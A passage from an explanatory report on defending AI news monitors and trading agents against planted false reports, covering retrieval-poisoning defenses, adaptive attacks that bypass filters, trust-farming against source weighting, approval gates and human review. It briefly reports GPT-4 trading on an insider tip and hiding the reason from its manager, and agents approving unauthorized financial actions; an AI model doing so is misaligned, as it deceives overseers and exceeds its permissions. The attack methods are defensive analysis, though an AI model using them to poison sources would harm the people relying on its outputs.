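RobustRAG did no better than having no defense, as expected from its guarantee, because the attacker could fill most of the five places. The last row shows that turning retrieval off would have worked about as well as ShieldRAG under this attack, because the model could answer most of the questions from memory. For example, none of the documents that ShieldRAG kept gave the number of seasons of the television series *The O.C.*, but the model still answered correctly that there were four. A model has no memory of an explosion that happened ten minutes ago, so these results are weak evidence of how well the defenses would work on breaking news.

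TRACE, the poison detector by Chen and colleagues, calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved documents pushes the model toward an answer. If the same influential words recur across several documents, it raises an alert, and those words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. At a balanced setting, it detected 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean searches. False alarms rose to 39 percent on a small set of questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the right answer, because TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from planted agreement. It would also miss a single false report, since no words would recur across documents.

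TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, depending on the model. An earlier tool, RAGForensics, took 5 to 17 seconds. It starts only after someone has noticed a wrong answer, then traces that answer to the documents responsible, so it is more useful for cleaning up a collection than for preventing the first error.

A defense that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Xu and colleagues found that few defenses have been tested against such attackers. They name RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources and over time, as notable exceptions.

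| Defense | Test against an attacker who adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | Yes, with subtler articles | Bypassed |
| Partitioned retrieval | Yes, with more articles | Bypassed |
| Both together | Yes, with up to sixteen subtler articles | 18% reversed, compared with 9% by chance |
| RobustRAG | Yes, by proof, for one false passage in ten | Guaranteed correct on 69–71% of multiple-choice questions |
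| ReliabilityRAG | By proof, if the contradiction checker is accurate enough; the main experiments used standard attacks | Not established for an attacker who targets the checker |
| ShieldRAG | Yes, but only against its word-overlap filter | Attack success rose from 20% to 27% |
| TRACE | The main tests used standard PoisonedRAG documents | Not established |

ShieldRAG's result is encouraging but narrow. The simulated attacker knew the filter's limits and could rewrite documents up to ten times per question to fit within them. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who could see the final answers, or one who also planted documents for the second search. Zhang and Stadie's attackers did not adjust their articles to evade the filter, so a determined attacker might do better than the table suggests.

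### Counting origins instead of outlets

All these methods treat retrieved documents as independent, but some may repeat others, as when Reuters repeated CNBC's false headline about a tariff pause. To check for corroboration, a monitor should trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Software can do part of this by following links and credits, grouping articles with nearly identical wording and comparing publication times. Each group then counts as one source, however many outlets it contains, which prevents the jump from 5 to 71 percent that a copied report caused in the convoy example.

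Matching the wording can miss false articles written from different angles, like those Lu and Zhang wrote, which could pass for separate reporting. A stricter test is whether each report contains something its writer must have obtained independently, such as a named witness, a photograph or an official log. Attackers can invent witnesses, but an analyst can then try to find the people named.

Telling a model to be careful does not replace a rule that counts sources. Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster moved further toward the attacker's side than the basic one, even though its instructions said that most such questions resolve "no" and that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. Zhang and Stadie suggest a fixed rule that discounts any event with only one source. In the AIA design, such a rule would act on doubts that the supervisor already writes down, without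 extra model calls. Zhang and Stadie also suggest requiring several independent origins, with near-duplicates counted as one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt several sources. Nobody has measured how much genuine news either rule would discard.

At 6:15 the port report has only one origin whether it is true or false, so requiring a second would delay every real alarm until someone else reported it. In a place with as little coverage as Myanmar, a second report might never come.

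### Learning which sources to trust

An operator may reasonably want to trust one excellent source over several poor ones. Xu and colleagues list RA-RAG, a system that weights sources by credibility. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), another survey, describes filters that combine estimates of a source's trustworthiness and consistency.

A simple weight follows from the odds calculation for warnings. If a source is right about yes-or-no claims with probability p, its report multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source gets the weight

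w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the software adds the weights on each side. A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2. One that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.4, so the first narrowly outweighs five of the second kind. The sum is valid only if the sources err independently, which means grouping copies first.

The software has to estimate p, the probability that a source's claim is correct, from the source's record. If someone has checked n of its past claims and found c correct, a common estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). A source with no record starts with an estimate of one half, which gives it a weight of zero.

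Often nobody has checked which past claims were true. The software can then start by trusting every source equally and treating the majority version of each claim as true. It scores the sources against those versions, adjusts their weights, and repeats the process until the weights settle. This works if most sources are honest and independent. But if one owner secretly runs six of the ten outlets covering a town, the software treats that owner's version of events as true in the first round and lowers the weight of the four honest outlets in every later round. The networks of fake local newspapers described earlier could corrupt the weights this way even if they fooled no readers.

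An attacker can also earn trust by publishing accurate reports first. Suppose a new site republishes 98 accurate reports from other outlets. Its estimated reliability is 99/100, which gives it a weight of 4.6. It then publishes one false report, which two established outlets deny. Each of them is right 90 percent of the time, so their weights total 4.4, and the system accepts the false report. After the operator discovers the lie, the site's record is still 98 correct out of 99, so its weight falls only to 3.9, well above the 2.2 of each established outlet.

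The operator can make this harder by giving no credit for claims that were already public, since repeating them takes no reporting. A cap on weights would keep any one source from outvoting two good ones. The operator should also reset a source's record to zero after a deliberate fabrication, rather than count it as one error in 99. But the cap would also limit an excellent specialist, and these rules would leave a new local outlet with little influence during its first real emergency.

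These defenses don't help when an attacker takes over a source that already carries a high weight because of its track record. When hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account, for example, their posts carried the agency's reputation.

### What a signature proves

Provenance standards address the narrower problem of whether an item came from its stated publisher. In a signed feed, the publisher's software computes a hash of each article and signs it with a secret key. The hash is a short string that changes if even one letter of the article changes. Anyone can use the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches the text. This check exposes changes made after signing, and a fake site using a real newspaper's name could not produce a valid signature.

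The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a similar standard for photos, video and other files. Its Content Credentials attach a signed record of who or what produced a file and how it was later edited. Software often strips these records when people upload or convert files, and most files never had one, so a missing credential is weak evidence that something is false.

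A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true. Applied to the earlier cases, signatures would have helped in only a few.

| Case | What a valid signature would establish | Would it expose the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| False bid for Avon | PTG's account filed the document, and Avon's did not | Only to a reader who then checked whether PTG existed |
| Columns under invented names | The newspaper published the column | No |
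| Altered war map | The institute's system published the map | No, unless each edit needed a second person's approval |
| Alleged heating of the Paris thermometer | The station recorded the temperature | No |
| Hijacked Associated Press account | The agency's account sent the tweet | Only if signing required a key that the hackers did not have |

The last case depends on where the publisher keeps its signing key. If the publishing system signs everything automatically, anyone who breaks into an account can publish signed stories, and the false port report would carry a valid signature. If an editor must approve each item with a key on a separate device, a stolen password isn't enough. However, this adds a step to every story, which a small newsroom may be unwilling to accept.

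Signatures also help only if the system uses them. A credential can't affect the answer if the software discards it when summarizing the article, as may have happened to the outlets' names in Lu and Zhang's tests.

Provenance is more useful after someone discovers the deception. A publisher can revoke the key an intruder used, and every system that stored the signatures can then find the items signed with that key. Xu and colleagues describe research that extends this record to cover the finished answer as well as the evidence. With that record, the relief agency could look up which of its alerts had relied on the port report.

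## Limiting what a false report can cause

Some false reports will get past any detector, so operators also need to limit what a system does after it accepts one. The relief agency's monitor held two ships within minutes of reading the false port report. The agency could have made the software wait, restricted it to smaller steps, or had someone call the harbor office first. But each measure also delays or weakens the response to a true report.

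### When a short wait is worthwhile

Suppose that 5 percent of urgent reports are false and that acting on a false one costs 100, in thousands of dollars. A short wait exposes 60 percent of the false reports before anyone acts on them, but it costs 2 whenever the report is true. Averaged over all urgent reports, waiting saves

0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3.0

and costs

0.95 × 2 = 1.9,

so the agency should wait. In general, let f be the share of reports that are false, d the share of false reports that the wait exposes, H the harm from acting on a false report, and w the cost of delaying the response to a true one. Waiting is worthwhile when

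f × d × H > (1 − f) × w.

The answer changes easily. With the other numbers fixed, waiting stops being worthwhile once w rises above about 3.2.

| Change to the example | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.9 | Wait |
| Speed matters more, so delaying a true response costs 5 | 3.0 | 4.75 | Act at once |
| Only 2 percent of reports are false | 1.2 | 1.96 | Act at once |
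| The wait exposes only 30 percent of false reports | 1.5 | 1.9 | Act at once |
| A second wait exposes 60 percent of the false reports that survived the first | 1.2 | 1.9 | Act after the first wait |

How long a system should wait before acting on a report depends on who can deny the report and how quickly. The Associated Press disowned the false tweet about the White House within minutes, but Avon took about an hour and a half to deny the false takeover bid. A ten-minute wait would have exposed the tweet but not the bid. An attacker can also release a false report when nobody is available to deny it. Someone also has to use the wait to look for independent evidence, because rereading the feeds may turn up only copies of the false report.

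Traders have less reason to wait for confirmation. Wang and Saxena point out that checking other sources takes up the minutes in which news is most valuable. In their simulation, a single false report made little difference to an account's final value, because ordinary price movements outweighed the effect of one trade. A trader who considers only their own losses might sensibly act at once, but other investors are harmed if thousands of agents make the same trade together.

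### Trading halts

A trading halt makes everyone wait. For most of the trading day, US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single company's stock for five minutes when its price moves too far from its recent average, usually 5 percent for the largest companies.

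These rules halt trading only when prices move past a set threshold, so they don't apply to false news with a smaller effect. The 2013 tweet lowered the S&P 500 by only 0.93 percent. The market-wide rule also applies only to falls, so it didn't cover the rise caused by the false 2025 headline about a tariff pause. Halts work better against a false report about one company, because it can move that company's share price a long way. Trading in Avon stopped after its shares had risen nearly 15 percent, but a five-minute pause would have ended long before the company denied the report.

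A halt doesn't reverse the trades made before it. Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, but they don't normally cancel a sale just because the seller believed a false report.

Badly designed trading halts may add to a panic. In January 2016, China's stock market began pausing trading after a 5 percent fall and closing for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. One explanation for the falls is that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

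### Smaller actions and stricter evidence

A cap on the size of the action a single report can trigger limits the damage without anyone having to decide whether the report is true. Wang and Saxena propose that no single unverified item should be able to change a trading agent's holdings by more than a set fraction, and that larger trades should require stronger evidence. If their simulated agent bought $16,000 of stock on a false report and the price then fell 5 percent, it would lose $800. Capping the order at 10 percent of the agent's $20,000 buying power would reduce the order to $2,000 and the loss to $100, but it would also reduce the profit from a true report in the same proportion.

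They have not tested the proposal. With a cap only on each item, an attacker who planted eight reports could still get the agent to order $16,000 of stock. The cap should therefore cover everything the agent does in response to one event, or within one day.

Software outside the model should enforce the cap, because a model might not follow limits in its instructions. Ren and colleagues describe a test by Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) with 36 attempts to get unauthorized financial actions approved. An agent with direct control accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. In another design, the model could only propose actions, which ordinary software checked against the agent's permissions. It rejected all 36 attempts and allowed all eight legitimate actions. Such checks would still allow a purchase that is within the agent's limits but based on a false report.

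Operators can also set different rules for actions that are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. The relief agency might use rules like these:

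| Response to the port report | Can the agency undo it? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Page the duty officer | Yes | One report |
| Slow the ships while the officer calls the harbor office | Mostly, though it loses some time | One report |
| Send the ships to another port | Only at considerable cost | Confirmation from the harbor office |
| Cancel the grain shipment | No | Confirmation from the harbor office and a manager's approval |

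Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, as when no one stops a convoy from driving into an attack, so the rules have to compare the worst result of acting with the worst result of not acting.

### What human reviewers catch

Short deadlines make people somewhat worse at recognizing false news. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 people judged 32 headlines. Those who had six seconds were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for those with no time limit.

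In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), 110 people judged news on their phones over two weeks. Limiting their reading time to seven seconds raised their accuracy ratings for false news by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but didn't significantly change their ratings for true news. Neither study tested professional analysts, who might do better, or decisions as serious as holding a ship.

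A wrong suggestion from a computer may impair even an expert's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

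Accepting a computer's advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not significantly change how often this bias occurred, but it made the effect more severe. A duty officer who sees the monitor's "high" rating before reading the port report may be affected in the same way. The agency could ask the officer to judge the report before seeing the rating.

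Frequent requests for approval can also lead users to let an agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do to the files.

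*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only actions with a higher impact or those the system is uncertain about. This would reduce the number of review requests, but uncertainty is a poor guide when the evidence is false. In the forecasting experiments, the models rarely flagged invented events as doubtful, so a system that relied on those flags would send few false reports to a person. Choosing cases by the size of the possible harm is safer.

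In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with deliberately inserted errors, because ordinary results can be misleading. If 5 percent of alerts are false, an officer who approves every alert will be right 95 percent of the time while catching no false ones. If the agency inserts 20 known false alerts over several months and the officer stops 12, it has a realistic estimate of how well the review catches them. The paper also says that reviewers need more time than a competent person takes to decide, and a tested way to stop the system before the harm occurs.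 For the port report, they also need a telephone to check the claim independently, because an officer who reads only the monitor's summary has less evidence than the model had.

### How Polymarket changed its rules

Polymarket's bets show how an operator can make a source harder to exploit without controlling it. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by August 31* reproduces a contract on the city of Myrnohrad from before the false advance appeared on the Institute for the Study of War's map in November 2025. The contract required only that the map show a particular intersection in red by the deadline. It excluded "temporary glitches or errors" but gave no method for identifying them.

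A later contract, copied in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?*, also requires the change to last through the institute's next full daily update, or until the next finalized update if the institute skips a day. The contract gives no reason for this added rule, but it is probably linked to the November incident.

The new rule would protect against an edit that the institute removes the next morning, but not against one that the staff fail to notice or one made by somebody who can change the finalized map. It also excludes some true events. If Russian troops entered a village and left before the next update, the advance might not count. That is acceptable in a betting contract, where a day's delay does little harm, but the same rule would make a warning system useless.

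Polymarket made a smaller change after the suspicious temperature readings in Paris. On April 19, 2026, it switched from the sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport to one at Paris–Le Bourget, according to its website, as reported by Insurance Journal. This moved the incentive for tampering from the old sensor to the new one. Le Bourget may be better protected, but the bets still depend on a single instrument.

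Using several stations would have been a stronger fix. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the April 15 spike. If three stations showed 18, 18 and 22°C, the median would still be 18, so an attacker would have to heat at least two sensors to change it. The payout can be large enough to justify some effort, since one bettor made $21,398 from a $119 bet that day.

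### Tracing a mistake and repairing it

When a report turns out to be false, the operator has to find every decision it affected. Ren and colleagues use an invented example to explain how. On day 1, an altered headline says that analysts have upgraded the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a trading agent saves a note that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review.

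The reviewer traces the orders back to the note and then to the headline, and finds that the original news feed never carried it. The reviewer then searches forward from the note, identifies both purchases, and rules out an unrelated bond trade on day 4. The reviewer can do this only if the system recorded these links as it made each decision.

Their November 2026 survey of research on trading agents lists five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision:

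- the inputs and when they arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the link between the order and its purpose
- the version and settings of the model
- any human approval or intervention

No study in the survey records all five items, and the closest record three. Alpha Arena, a public contest in which AI models trade real money, records the inputs, the reasoning and the links to orders. Gong and colleagues' design records approvals but not the reasoning behind a trade. The survey covers published research, so it doesn't show what trading firms keep privately.

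The agent's explanation can't replace these records. In an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. A reviewer can get better evidence by rerunning the decision without the false headline. But in another study, the most capable models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. A single rerun could therefore differ by chance, so the reviewer would need to run the decision many times both with and without the headline.

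Firms also shouldn't wait for a loss before investigating. In a study of attacks on teams of trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero. Many corrupted decisions did no immediate damage, so a review triggered only by losses would have missed them.

A retraction should start the same search. The system needs to match the correction to the original report, even if the correction appears elsewhere, as Avon's press release did. It should then mark every stored copy as withdrawn, so that its collection program doesn't treat another copy as new evidence. Retractions need checking too, because an attacker could issue a false one to suppress a true warning.

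Clearing memory means removing the false report, the notes based on it and any later notes based on those. Restoring an old backup would do this quickly but also delete everything true the agent had learned since. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that restoring a system can leave the system's effects on the outside world unrepaired. For example, deleting the port report from the agency's monitor doesn't recover the hours its ships spent waiting.

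Reversing an action requires reliable records, even when it looks easy. In the NVIDIA example, the broker filled only 800 of the 1,000 shares ordered on day 5, so the agent owned 2,800 shares but its own count was 3,000. If it sold 3,000 to reverse its purchases, it would sell 200 shares it didn't have. The firm should check the broker's records before reversing the purchases.

Existing record-keeping rules don't clearly cover an agent's memory. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. US rules require brokers to preserve their business records in a form that reveals alterations, but it's unclear whether those records include an agent's prompts and stored notes.

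### Who is legally responsible

Someone who spreads a false report to profit from a change in share prices can be liable under laws much older than AI trading agents. In the United States, these include the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Enforcement can reach a trader abroad, but it can be slow. The $470,000 penalty in the Avon case came nearly five years after the false filing.

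Laws against computer tampering can apply when someone alters a source. On May 4, 2026, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation into the weather sensors, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. If someone heated the air around a thermometer without touching its software, a court may have to decide whether that counts as interfering with a data system.

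Insiders who falsify a source may be harder to prosecute. Syzov reports that on the day the Institute for the Study of War announced the unauthorized edit to its map, it removed from its website the name of an employee who had worked on the map. Unnamed sources said he had been dismissed. The institute would not comment, and none of this establishes that he made the edit. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't violate the main US hacking law's ban on exceeding authorized access just by using access they already have for an improper purpose. If an employee with permission to edit a map falsified it, prosecutors might have to rely on fraud law or on a separate ban on damaging data.

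An operator deceived by false news is usually a victim of manipulation, but may still be responsible for poor controls. EU rules require investment firms that use trading algorithms to have limits on orders and a way to shut the algorithms down. According to Ren and colleagues, the EU's securities regulator said in February 2026 that firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from other companies. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models, but the new guidance does not cover AI agents.

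Betting sites can face penalties under gambling law even if nobody proves that a bettor tampered with a source. In July 2026, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers in France to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling, not because of sensor tampering. It also criticized the site for not checking users' identities. Without those checks, investigators may know which account won a suspicious bet but not who owned it. The bettor who made $21,398 on the Paris temperature used a pseudonym and later deleted the account.
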